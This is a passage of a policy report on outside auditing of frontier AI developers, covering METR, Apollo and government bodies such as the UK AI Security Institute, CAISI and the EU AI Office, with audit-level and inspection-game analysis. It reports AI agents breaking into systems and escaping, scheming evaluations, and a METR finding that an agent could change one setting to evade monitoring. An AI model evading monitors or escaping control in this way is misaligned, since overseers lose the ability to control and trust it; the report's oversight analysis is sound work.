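Irregular said it was reading more transcripts by hand, had set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions, and would agree each test's setup with the client in writing. It also plans to publish a paper on best practice and to keep checking its fictional names, since someone can register a matching domain at any time. These changes are sensible, but Woodward complained that Irregular gave no dates, named nobody responsible and offered no way for outsiders to verify the improvements. By November, Lahav had still disclosed few technical details.

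METR may supply some of them. Its agreement with Anthropic runs for an initial eight weeks and gives it access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. But the agreement is with only one of Irregular's clients, so METR may learn little about what happened in the tests of Meta's and Google's models.

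## Governments as the backstop

METR's agreement covers only one of Irregular's clients. The European Commission can demand documents from all four clients and fine any company that misleads it. A government can set by law many of the terms that METR, Apollo and Accenture have to negotiate, including who gets access and what happens after a bad report. But it has to supply the inspectors or make sure that someone else does.

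Three public bodies come closest to filling this role for advanced AI:

| | UK AI Security Institute | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Less than a third of the UK institute's staff | 145, including 38 on AI safety and 34 on compliance |
| Powers over developers | None | None | Can demand information and access to models, order corrections and impose fines |
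| Other duties | Research, grants, work with security agencies | Setting standards, testing foreign models, opposing foreign regulation of US technology | Copyright and transparency rules, AI built into very large online platforms |

### Britain's institute

Developers give Britain's AI Security Institute access voluntarily, since it has no regulatory powers. Its main strength is its staff. It lists more than 100 technical employees, about four times as many as METR, and funding of £66 million a year. In October 2026, the government promised it another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That would raise its yearly budget by about 60 per cent if spread over three years, or nearly triple it if spent in one.

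The institute finds real faults. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July, notes that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list multiple vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. The institute also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI. METR has no comparable way to get a worrying result to someone who can act on it.

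However, a large staff is little use without access to models, as the institute learned when the US government told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold theirs. Parliament could give the institute a legal right to test models before their release in Britain, but a developer could respond by releasing them elsewhere first.

State testers can also cause accidents, as the institute's unauthorised activity on the live internet showed. Its 122 test runs in July 2026 illustrate both the reach and the risk of government testing. A public body that runs such tests should follow the practices Anthropic now asks of its contractors, including live monitoring of every run.

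The institute also runs the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems act as intended. OpenAI has pledged £5.6 million of the fund's £27 million, according to *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, a release from DSIT, the British technology ministry. The fund supports about 60 projects in eight countries, so OpenAI is not paying the people who test its models. Still, the institute now has a reason to stay on good terms with a company it tests, and the government could easily have found that fifth of the fund elsewhere.

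The October budget also gave £40 million to a new National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*. OpenAI set the dates and agreed the questions for the Hugging Face investigation. A state unit could set its own dates and questions, but only if it has the power to demand evidence. Otherwise, it would need an invitation, as METR and Redwood did.

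### America's centre

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. It has about $15 million this year, and Transformer reports that the British institute has almost six times as much. IFP, a Washington think tank, argues that CAISI's budget is too small for its tasks. Jay Obernolte, a congressman who wants to write CAISI into law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The bill that has progressed furthest, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would give CAISI $20 million, because a House rule kept members from proposing more.

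CAISI's lack of authority may be a bigger problem than its funding. Transformer describes CAISI's technical staff as among the strongest in Washington, but nobody in the federal government or at the leading AI companies has to listen to them. This became clear when the administration imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but its results apparently had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

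The United States therefore has an expert checker with no authority and a government that can act without consulting it. The government can stop a model, which is a far heavier penalty than anything METR can threaten. But a penalty deters a company from cutting corners only if cutting corners makes the penalty more likely. If officials are as likely to block a safe model as a dangerous one (*d* equals *α* in the earlier inspection game), even an enormous penalty won't deter the company.

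In June, the administration also stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer. In a letter of 26 June, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) raised reports of the halt with the national cyber director and the head of the White House science office. The halt may not cover everything, since NIST lists a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in mid-June. If the administration allows reports only on foreign models, Americans will have to trust their own companies about the faults of American ones.

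One of CAISI's official duties gives it a reason to keep quiet about faults in American models. NIST says CAISI must represent US interests "against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". Publishing evidence that an American model is dangerous would be awkward for an office that also urges foreign governments to regulate such models lightly.

Politics has also affected CAISI's staffing. In April, the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days into the job. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. METR's critics worry that companies will reward friendly evaluators, but a government can also choose its evaluators for reasons unrelated to safety.

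The AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI's role into law, making it harder to sideline. It also calls for a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST and have more authority. Some lawmakers have considered moving it out of the Commerce Department because that department's main mission is economic growth. These changes would help protect CAISI's staff, but a president could still ignore their findings unless the law made some decision depend on them.

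### The EU's new powers

The EU AI Office is the only one of the three that can force a developer to cooperate. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, acting through the office, has been able to investigate providers of general-purpose AI models. The Commission's main powers, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), are to request information and documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, require a company to correct faults or reduce risks, and fine it up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

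A few months earlier, the Commission had to rely on goodwill. By May, it had met Anthropic four or five times about Mythos without getting access to the model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The British institute could test Mythos, and OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a different model, GPT-5.5 Cyber. The EU therefore had a law on dangerous models but no test results of its own for the one that worried its officials most. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, promised that from August "requests for information and, where necessary, access to models will become mandatory", quoted by Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

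The office's staff has not grown as quickly as its powers. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reported that two of its six teams, one for regulation and compliance and one for AI safety, had 72 people between them. The Commission has proposed 38 more people for enforcement, if the 2027 budget allows. In a study cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the think tank Pour Demain called for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose AI by 2030. Even if all 38 new staff joined those two teams, they would have only 110.

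On 29 August, the office sent its first binding requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set went to developers, including some of the most advanced, and covered safety, security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If the compliance team handled all these copyright cases, it would have about one person per company and almost nobody left for safety.

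Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI thinks the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. This resembles Kleiman's targeted enforcement. The office would then neglect some of its legal duties, and companies that expected to be overlooked might comply less.

Touzet told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. Four months in, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' break-ins but had not opened a formal case against either. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December that proceedings might start that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

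This is a slow response to attacks in the spring and summer, but the delay is unsurprising because the office had to build a case that could survive in court. The office can fine companies for incorrect or misleading answers, which makes its letters stronger than they look. But written answers have the same weakness as the risk reports that METR reviewed, since the company decides how to describe what happened. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate the model itself. How often it does so will depend on how much time its 38 safety specialists have.

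The AI Act may also leave out some of the riskiest models. It exempts some research activities, and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If that argument fails, Europe will have strong powers over the models companies sell but weak ones over those they use internally, where METR looked for rogue deployments.

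### How many inspectors a government needs

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes for risky products and services. Eight are American, including those for aviation, medical software and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants, and the ninth is the EU's regime for large online platforms. The paper divides each audit into three steps (developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it) and examines whether public or private auditors carry out each one.

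Public bodies did more of the auditing where four things were high: the possible harm to outsiders, uncertainty about the risks, the cost of verifying companies' claims and the sensitivity of the information. In aviation, the regulator takes part in all three steps. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body checks the auditors, because it could hardly test the huge number of different devices itself. AI has few leading developers, so a public body could do more of the auditing itself.

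Stein and colleagues concluded that governments should take a direct part in the most critical tests of AI models, especially those that examine a model's inner workings or use extensive tools to draw out its abilities. These tests need secret information and can reveal how to misuse a model. Private auditors could do more standard work under public supervision, such as checking a company's management and security or running benchmark tests that need only ordinary access. Accenture and Faculty would still have plenty of work under this arrangement, but the state or specialists it appoints would largely do the work Amodei most wanted from embedded evaluators.

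For a country the size of the United States, the researchers estimated that a public body would need hundreds of auditing staff if AI's risks stay high and a few companies dominate the market. They based this on regulators in comparable industries, and also estimated how many people each task would need within one to three years:

| Work on one new model | People needed for a month |
|---|---|
| Experts trying to make the model misbehave | 10 to 100 |
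| Tests of dangerous abilities and tendencies, with full access | 10 to 100 |
| Studies of how people interact with the model | 10 to 100 |
| Studies of its effects on society | 10 to 100 |
| Judging the evidence | 3 to 20 |
| Managing the project | 2 to 5 |

Adding these up gives between 45 and 425 people for a month. This exaggerates the spread, because the six tasks are unlikely to all come out at the same extreme. A body that audited one important new model every month would therefore need at least 45 people working on audits full-time. The EU's safety team has 38, and they have other duties. The British institute could manage 45, but would fall well short if the true number were in the middle of the range.

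These estimates are rough, as Stein and colleagues admit. They assumed that a regime works best when its auditors suit the risks, without measuring whether any of the nine regimes worked. They scaled their main estimate to an American AI industry worth $25 billion in 2024. The industry has grown since, though AI tools may let each auditor do more.

They are most uncertain about how dangerous AI is. They scored each industry from 1 to 3 on features such as possible harm, uncertainty and market concentration. Accounting averaged 1.43 and nuclear cybersecurity 2.66. Advanced AI could score anywhere from 1.7 to 2.86, so it might need an auditing regime only a little stricter than accounting's, or one stricter than nuclear cybersecurity's. If the higher score is right, a government that waits to find out will be short of staff, because inspectors take years to train.

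The mix of staff also matters. The study reproduces figures showing that monitors made up 98 per cent of the combined monitors and lawyers at America's Food and Drug Administration, but only 3 per cent at the Federal Trade Commission. An agency made up mostly of lawyers can punish a company once someone has found a fault, but it is poorly equipped to look for faults itself. The AI Office's mix looks better, as Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that most of the safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

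### Laws that rely on private auditors

A government that can't hire hundreds of inspectors can order companies to hire outside inspectors themselves, but few rules do this yet. The US public radio network NPR reported in late September that no law required companies to have outsiders evaluate their models. The EU's AI Act only recommends outside evaluations for large developers, although the AI Office asked about them in its first binding requests.

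The White House Accord of 29 September is the weakest form of government backstop. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. Because the Accord is voluntary, each company can choose its auditor, negotiate the terms and carry on after a bad report. OpenAI can therefore present four agreements whose scope it controls as fulfilling the Accord.

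The Accord also does not provide auditors. If each of the six signatories wanted a team the size of METR's at Anthropic, they would need 36 people in total, more than METR's entire technical staff.

A draft federal law, the Great American AI Act, goes further. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, would have CAISI license and oversee private "verification organizations" and require leading developers to use one. This would stop a company from choosing a friendly but unqualified auditor. Transformer notes that companies would not have to follow their auditors' recommendations. The draft would secure admission and part of capacity, but it relies mostly on the threat of embarrassment to meet the consequence condition.

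The draft would address supply in part by authorising $100 million for CAISI, which would need staff to decide which auditors deserve a licence. Strict licensing would still make the shortage of auditors worse at first. If only three organisations qualified, each would have a strong bargaining position and might be less afraid of losing a client, but companies would have to wait for audits. In July, the draft had little chance of passing in the current Congress because most Democrats thought it would override too many state laws. Its sponsors have been trying to pass parts of it separately.

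Under SB 315 in Illinois, annual audits begin in 2028. A separate state bill, the FRONTIER Act, would also have companies use private auditors. In California, the 2025 version of SB 813 proposed that the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and that certified developers get some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405, from the same year, proposed a state register of AI auditors.

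SB 813 offered certified companies legal protection as a reward, instead of penalizing those that weren't certified. In the inspection game, the risk of losing that protection deters a company as much as the risk of a fine of the same value. But if companies can choose between several certifiers, they will tend to prefer the most lenient, which gives certifiers a reason to lower their standards. The attorney general would have to watch the certifiers closely to prevent this. Legal protection could also leave victims with less compensation when a certifier had been too lenient.

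AB 1405's register is a modest idea, but it would let a legislature count the auditors before requiring every company to hire one. Illinois's start date gives audit firms time to train people for work they know is coming. The firms will have to recruit many of those people from METR, government institutes and the developers themselves, which also need them.

### What a legal duty adds

The best case for a legal duty is that it binds a company even when keeping its promise hurts its business. Anthropic could ask METR to leave and OpenAI could decline to renew Apollo's agreement, and each would risk mainly its reputation, but the Commission doesn't need a company's invitation. A law also applies to a company's rivals, so a developer that waits for an audit is less exposed to a less careful competitor releasing a model first. Meta declined to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for model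 developers, but the AI Act's duties apply to it anyway.

The penalty also has to be large enough to deter. The maximum fine, three per cent of a year's turnover, is about 11 days' sales. If a company thought it had a one in five chance of that fine, it would expect to lose about two days' sales, which might be less than it could gain by releasing a model weeks before a rival. The Commission's power to order corrections could worry a developer more, since having to withdraw or rebuild a model might cost it far more than 11 days' sales.

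A law that imposes a duty on companies still doesn't oblige the government to enforce it. CAISI's testers had a lot to say about Mythos, but the officials who made the decision were apparently listening to others. The European Commission faces pressure from outside the EU. After it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Companies that expect the Commission to give way will take its threats less seriously, even if the law is clear.

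Governments could limit their own discretion to some extent. For example, a law could require the AI Office to publish which models it had evaluated, or to explain within a fixed time why it had taken no action after a serious finding. Officials could still decide to do nothing, but they would have to defend the decision in public. Such a law would also need to protect the agency's staffing, because the savings-bank supervisors of the 1980s had full legal authority but still could not supervise once most of them had resigned.

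### When the law requires audits but auditors are scarce

The main argument against an audit duty is that it can produce many reports but few real audits. The Gujarat factories had to file audits by law, and most did, but many of the reports were false. A milder failure could happen with AI if a law requires only that a company have an audit, because the company can then comply with the cheapest kind.

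Stein and colleagues estimate that checking a developer's systems for managing quality and risk, judging the results and running the project would take roughly five to 38 weeks of one person's work. They estimate that a single expert attempt to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model would take ten people at least a month, or about 43 weeks of one person's work. A company could list both in its accounts as "outside safety audit". The first is useful for checking whether the company follows its own procedures, but it shows little about what the model can do.

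Even competent auditors can produce a thin audit if they have too little time. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test Astra's biological abilities before its release, but SecureBio received four. According to NPR, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators' working conditions. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit the time it had and disclosed this, but readers still learned less about a model with potentially dangerous skills.

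SecureBio's experience seems to be common. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, said evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release, and he expects this to get worse. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, blames the companies' bargaining power. He wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. Specifying the extent matters as much as requiring the evaluations, because otherwise a four-day test would satisfy the law.

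A shortage of auditors would put the same pressure on every company at once. Suppose a law requires ten developers to have an annual audit, and a thorough audit takes five person-years of work. The developers would need 50 full-time auditors between them. Twenty auditors could do only four thorough audits a year, or ten with 40 per cent of the work each. A legal deadline favours the ten shallower audits, because non-experts would notice a missing report but not a shallow one.

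Thin audits could still deter cheating, which favours a legal duty. Suppose a thorough audit finds 80 per cent of violations and a thin one finds 32 per cent. In the original example, a company gains 10 from a violation and loses 50 if caught, so a thin audit that is certain to happen carries an expected penalty of 16. That is enough to deter a company that knows it is breaking the rules. Thin audits of ten companies are also better than thorough audits of four chosen at random, which would carry the same expected penalty but leave six companies unexamined each year.

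The advantage depends on someone acting on what the auditors find. If only half the findings led to a penalty, the expected penalty would fall to 8 and the company would gain by cheating. Thin audits also work poorly for faults the developer doesn't know about, because deterrence can't remove them and the auditor would miss two out of three.

A law could make the shortage of auditors easier to see by setting a minimum depth for audits as well as a deadline. For example, it could require that auditors get 20 business days with the finished model, and let a company postpone the audit only if it also postponed the release. The shortage would then cause delays that companies, customers and legislators noticed, and companies would have a reason to help train more auditors. Developers would object that a shortage they did not cause was holding back a safe model, and sometimes they would be right.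 Without the minimum, however, the same shortage would allow unsafe models to be released with audit reports that looked complete.

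## Designs that make outside audits more dependable

A law that sets a minimum depth for audits needs a way to describe depth. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how confident an auditor can be in its conclusions. The levels differ in how long the auditors stay, how much they see and how much they must rely on the company's word.

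### Four levels of assurance

| Level | The audit | What it can detect | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months on one AI system, mostly through a remote connection, with some internal documents and interviews | Dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests; glaring gaps between policies and documents; basic failures of safeguards | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment |
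| AAL-2, moderate assurance | At least several months on one or more systems and on company practice, with partial access to model internals, extensive documents and interviews across departments | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; cherry-picked test results; basic security failures | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
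| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years, with full access to models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment and corner-cutting; significant safety gaps; undisclosed major training runs; changes that undo earlier findings | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself; compromised hardware suppliers |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous, with several independent teams, tamper-evident records, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new ways of cheating; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

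An AAL-1 auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that one system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor could say that it had repeated the company's own tests and that the company had followed its release rules this time. An AAL-3 auditor could rule out undisclosed training runs above an agreed size. At AAL-4, the conclusion should hold even if the company had tried hard to cheat, as countries would want from an arms control treaty.

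The biggest step is from AAL-2 to AAL-3. Auditors at the two lower levels can catch mistakes and carelessness, but they assume that nobody at the company is actively deceiving them.

Brundage and colleagues put the cost very roughly at $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the top two. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

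The arrangements of late 2026 don't fit these levels neatly. METR's team is at Anthropic for the long term, as an AAL-3 auditor would be, but it can't see model architecture, whereas an AAL-3 auditor may examine anything. Apollo's four months at OpenAI are long enough for AAL-2, but Apollo may study only the agreed claims.

The levels mainly help with honest reporting, because readers can see from them what a clean report rules out. But they could also mislead, since an auditor could send one part-time employee for six months and call the result AAL-2. A level therefore means little unless the auditor also says how much work it did.

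### Three sets of terms

Within three weeks of the September pledges, three groups published terms for embedded evaluation. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter came first. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026), written for the research nonprofit GovAI, then compared the options in detail. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) covers only the risk that models covertly subvert their developers. The next day, Apollo's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) set out the four claims that Apollo is now testing at OpenAI.

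| | AI Evaluator Forum | GovAI (Charnock and colleagues) | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | No length given | Continuous; repeated shorter reviews only as a stopgap | Persistent access |
| Reporting | Public findings, evidence and terms, after a time-limited redaction process | Detailed public reports at least every quarter, plus a published response from the company | Public reports on whether the evidence supports each safety claim |
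| Resources | Access like that of senior risk staff; funding that survives unflattering findings | Access like that of comparable staff; more evaluators as the scope grows | Warns that evaluations with too few resources may not amount to much |

The proposals differ most over scope. Apollo wants evaluators to verify or refute specific safety claims. This makes a shortage of staff visible, because a team that runs out of time has to leave some claims untested. But evaluators can miss a danger that no claim covers. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to go beyond an agreed minimum and look for problems that nobody has thought of.

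The letter and GovAI's recommendations are vague about capacity. For example, a company could follow GovAI's recommendation of continuous assessment with a single evaluator. The voluntary standard AEF-1 is more concrete, calling for 20 business days in many cases. METR, Transluce and SecureBio adopted it early, and the letter's signatories want terms like these to become enforceable.

### Teams reserved for one company

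A resident audit team stays available because an emergency at another client can't take its staff away. Britain and America already use resident inspectors in other fields. According to Charnock and colleagues, who recommend the approach for AI, the US nuclear regulator stations at least two inspectors at every plant, and a federal bank regulator keeps examiners permanently at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. Residents don't have to relearn the company's systems for each audit, and they can check whether a fix still works after the next update.

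Reserving staff is expensive. In the earlier example of five companies sharing one team, 18 per cent of emergencies got no help when they arose independently, and 80 per cent got none when they all came at once. A resident team at each company would make sure every emergency got help in either case, but would take five times the staff. A cheaper compromise is a small team at each company and a shared reserve for serious incidents.

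Resident auditors can also become too friendly with the people they watch. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York had examiners inside the largest banks before the 2008 financial crisis. In 2009, it asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out why its supervision had not worked better. The supervisors he interviewed said that staff deferred too much to banks and were reluctant to speak up inside the Fed. They had legal powers and public salaries, but they depended on the banks for information and wanted to keep relations good. METR has acknowledged a similar concern about its relationships with AI companies.

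Beim relied on interviews at one institution after a disaster, so his review can't show how much the examiners' deference contributed to it. The review also gives no reason to do without resident evaluators. When savings banks in the Dallas district lost most of their supervisors, they took more risk. A better remedy is to rotate residents, make them wait before they can join the company they assessed, and have colleagues outside the company review their findings. GovAI suggests the outside review for organisations too small to rotate, because rotation needs spare evaluators.

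### Surprise checks and a published order

Unannounced checks can help evaluators see a company's normal practice. A company that knows the date of a review can tidy its records and prepare its staff beforehand. Charnock and colleagues describe a system in which the developer knows that a check could come within an agreed period but doesn't know when. International nuclear inspectors and American drug inspectors already make unannounced visits.

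Surprise visits are hard to arrange because AI companies need time to vet visitors, set up secure laptops and schedule interviews. A resident team would already have these arrangements in place, so it could choose what to check next at random without arriving unannounced. Suppose a company's work has ten areas, and the team draws one of the ten at random each month. Any given area has a 72 per cent chance (1 − 0.9¹²) of at least one check in a year, and its managers can't predict which months it will be checked.

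Announced priority, which Chassang and colleagues tested, can help an auditor with limited staff cover many companies when compliance is easy to see. The auditor could announce that it will first visit whichever company is latest in publishing a promised risk report. Companies that publish on time then take up none of its staff's time. They might also conclude that nobody will visit them, as the lowest-ranked debtors in Lima seem to have done, so the auditor should reserve some visits for a random draw among all companies. Announced priority does nothing to stop companies from publishing false reports.

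### Payment through a pool, with repeat audits

In Gujarat, auditors reported far more honestly when a lottery assigned them, a central fund paid them and other teams repeated some of their readings. A similar pool for AI would make audit reports more honest. Developers would pay into a fund, an independent board would choose the auditors, and a second team would repeat part of the work. At AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the company to pay the auditor, and they urged researchers to make progress on alternatives to client payment by the end of 2026.

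These audits would cost little for companies of this size. AAL-2 audits of six developers would cost $6 million in total at the low end of the estimate, and repeating a fifth of the work would add $1.2 million. Together, that is less than 4 per cent of the $200 million a year that Anthropic alone expects to invest in its evaluation work with Accenture.

A voluntary pool of audit funding is weak because its biggest contributors can threaten to leave. A compulsory levy is safer, but it doesn't remove all of the companies' influence. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has charged drug companies fees since 1992 to help pay for its reviews. A company can't choose its reviewers, but Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and the industry helps negotiate the terms.

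Until a pool exists, auditors could limit how much they earn from any one client. In other industries, a client that provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of an auditor's fees can count as a threat to independence. An evaluator that served only six AI developers, each paying the same, would get nearly 17 per cent of its fees from each and exceed both limits. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher limit for this reason.

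### Several auditors with different remits

A single evaluator can spend all its time on the wrong question. The AI Evaluator Forum's signatories want companies to admit several organisations with different expertise, and to let them publish their disagreements with each other and with company staff. One might test models while another examines security. A third could check whether the company follows its own safety rules. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* describes this kind of check, but OpenAI's first four agreements do not cover it.

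This design helps auditors examine the right things, but only if someone also looks at how the company's systems fit together. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit of one system can still give the wrong impression of the company. The flagship model may be well controlled while a riskier internal model goes unexamined, or two components that are safe on their own may be dangerous in combination.

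METR found a fault of this kind in its March test at Anthropic. The monitoring covered only activity that another part of the system had labelled as coming from Claude Code, so an agent could change one setting, lose the label and avoid monitoring entirely. An auditor who tested only the monitor might have passed it, because it worked on all the activity it received.

Brundage and colleagues would make one lead auditor responsible for the whole audit, with specialists working under it. Adding auditors costs more, takes up more of the company's time and draws on the same few experts. If staff are so scarce that four organisations could each do only a quarter of a proper job, starting with two is better.

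### A supervisor for the auditors

Evaluators have no uniform rules, as NPR reported, so even a careless one can call its work an audit. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron accounting scandal. The PCAOB reviews a selection of financial audits, reads the auditors' working papers, and can fine auditors or bar them from the work.

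A supervisor like this would mainly make reporting more honest. It could also check whether an audit had enough skilled staff to justify its assurance level, which readers can't do if the evidence is confidential.

The PCAOB's record is mixed. In its 2023 inspections, it found that auditors had lacked sufficient evidence for their opinions in about 46 per cent of the audits it reviewed. It picks many of those audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Still, after two decades of supervision, poorly supported audits were not rare. The accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect, with help from people who had worked at the board. In 2019, KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges over this and over staff who cheated on training exams.

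An AI supervisor would have to keep secret which audits it plans to reopen, and limit how freely people move between its staff and the auditors'. It would also compete with the auditors for experts, which is a good reason to start small. If auditors complete ten major audits a year, the supervisor could reopen just one or two. The auditors would not know which, so they would have a reason to do all ten properly.

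### Published scope, hours and gaps

Publishing what an audit involved is the cheapest of these designs, and *Audit Cards* (2025) offers a template. Auditors would state their expertise, how the client selected and paid them, their conflicts of interest, the access they had, and the time, money and computing power they used. They would also state what would make their findings obsolete.

Such a card helps with honest reporting and shows when an audit had too little capacity or was poorly aimed. A reader learns much less from "Six people examined Anthropic" than from a card showing that two of them spent 30 days on monitoring and nobody looked at training data. Time spent doesn't measure skill, but it can show that an audit was too short to support its conclusions.

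An expiry date on an audit certificate matters because AI systems change quickly. Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to name the model version and safety settings it covers, and to lapse or drop to a lower level when something important changes. They admit that nobody agrees yet on which changes are important.

A company that hosts evaluators will usually know already what they aren't checking, but the public won't. If the evaluators publish a list of these gaps, attackers may learn from it too. To make the list harder for the company or attackers to exploit, evaluators can publish it after each quarter instead of before, keep security details vague, and check some of the gaps in the next quarter without saying which.

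### A route to the board and the authorities

Clear escalation procedures can make companies more likely to act on auditors' findings. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators first take their findings to a named senior employee responsible for safety. If the concern is serious or the response is poor, they should take it to the board or a similar body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. As a later step, Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to be able to report grave problems that the company has failed to fix to a government body. The company would also publish which recommendations it accepts and why it rejects others. The AI Evaluator Forum's signatories ask for "prompt and unfiltered communication" with boards from the start.

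This takes almost no evaluator time, and informal goodwill already works for easy problems. In METR's March test, Anthropic took no more than 24 hours to fix a bug that had left some agent activity unmonitored. But METR's public account describes no formal route that METR could have used if Anthropic had refused. Goodwill is least reliable when a repair is expensive, for example because it delays a launch.

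Directors may want the launch to go ahead as much as managers do, and officials may do nothing, as seems to have happened with CAISI's test results. But after a written warning, directors can't later claim that nobody told them. The harder problem is that a company may refuse to admit evaluators who can report it to the government. Until the law requires companies to allow such reports, contracts should at least preserve evaluators' rights as whistleblowers.

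### What the company must do if there is no audit

All these designs leave open what happens when the promised audit doesn't take place or isn't finished. If the company can carry on regardless, a shortage of auditors does it no harm and even saves it some trouble. A rule that the company can't proceed without the audit would change this. In American meat production, for example, the law forbids slaughter unless a federal inspector is present. Similarly, an AI company could agree, or a law could require it, to delay a model's release until the auditors have finished.

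The inspection game shows how much such a rule can matter. Suppose a company gains 10 by skipping a safety test and loses 50 if an auditor finds out, and auditors check 10 per cent of its releases.

| Change | Coverage | Penalty | Expected loss if audits catch everything | Expected loss if audits catch half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 50 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Double the coverage | 20% | 50 | 10 | 5 |
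| Double the penalty | 10% | 100 | 10 | 5 |
| Double both | 20% | 100 | 20 | 10 |
| Release waits for an audit | 100% | 50 | 50 | 25 |

At first, the company expects to lose only 5, so it skips the test. Doubling either the coverage or the penalty raises the expected loss to 10, which equals its gain from skipping. But if audits catch only half of the violations, either change alone leaves the expected loss at 5, which is again too little to deter the company. Raising it to 10 then requires both changes.

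If models can't be released until they have been audited, a shortage of auditors leads to delays rather than unaudited releases. If auditors have time for only one release in ten, the other nine wait. Because every released model has been audited, the expected loss is 25 even if audits catch only half of the violations.

The rule is also cheap to enforce. Anyone can see whether a model is on sale and whether the auditors have said they finished, so checking takes no skilled staff. A company that broke the rule would almost certainly pay the penalty, so a penalty of 50 would deter any company that gained less than that by releasing early.

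The default therefore fixes the problems of auditor access and capacity, although it supplies no auditors itself. A company that withholds documents delays its own model. A company that loses $10 million for each week of delay has good reason to help pay for more auditors, because a whole AAL-2 audit might cost little more than $1 million.

Meat inspection shows how strong this motive can be. In early 2013, automatic budget cuts threatened to put federal meat inspectors on unpaid leave, which would have stopped production across the country. The industry lobbied for the inspectors, and within weeks Congress moved $55 million to keep them at work. The savings-bank supervisors who left Little Rock had no such support, because the banks could operate without them.

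A company waiting on an audit also has a strong reason to press the auditor to finish, and drug reviews offer some evidence of how that pressure can cause problems. In return for fees that drug companies began paying in 1992, the FDA accepted target dates for its decisions. A drug still can't go on sale without approval, so the company has to wait while the reviewer works to a deadline.

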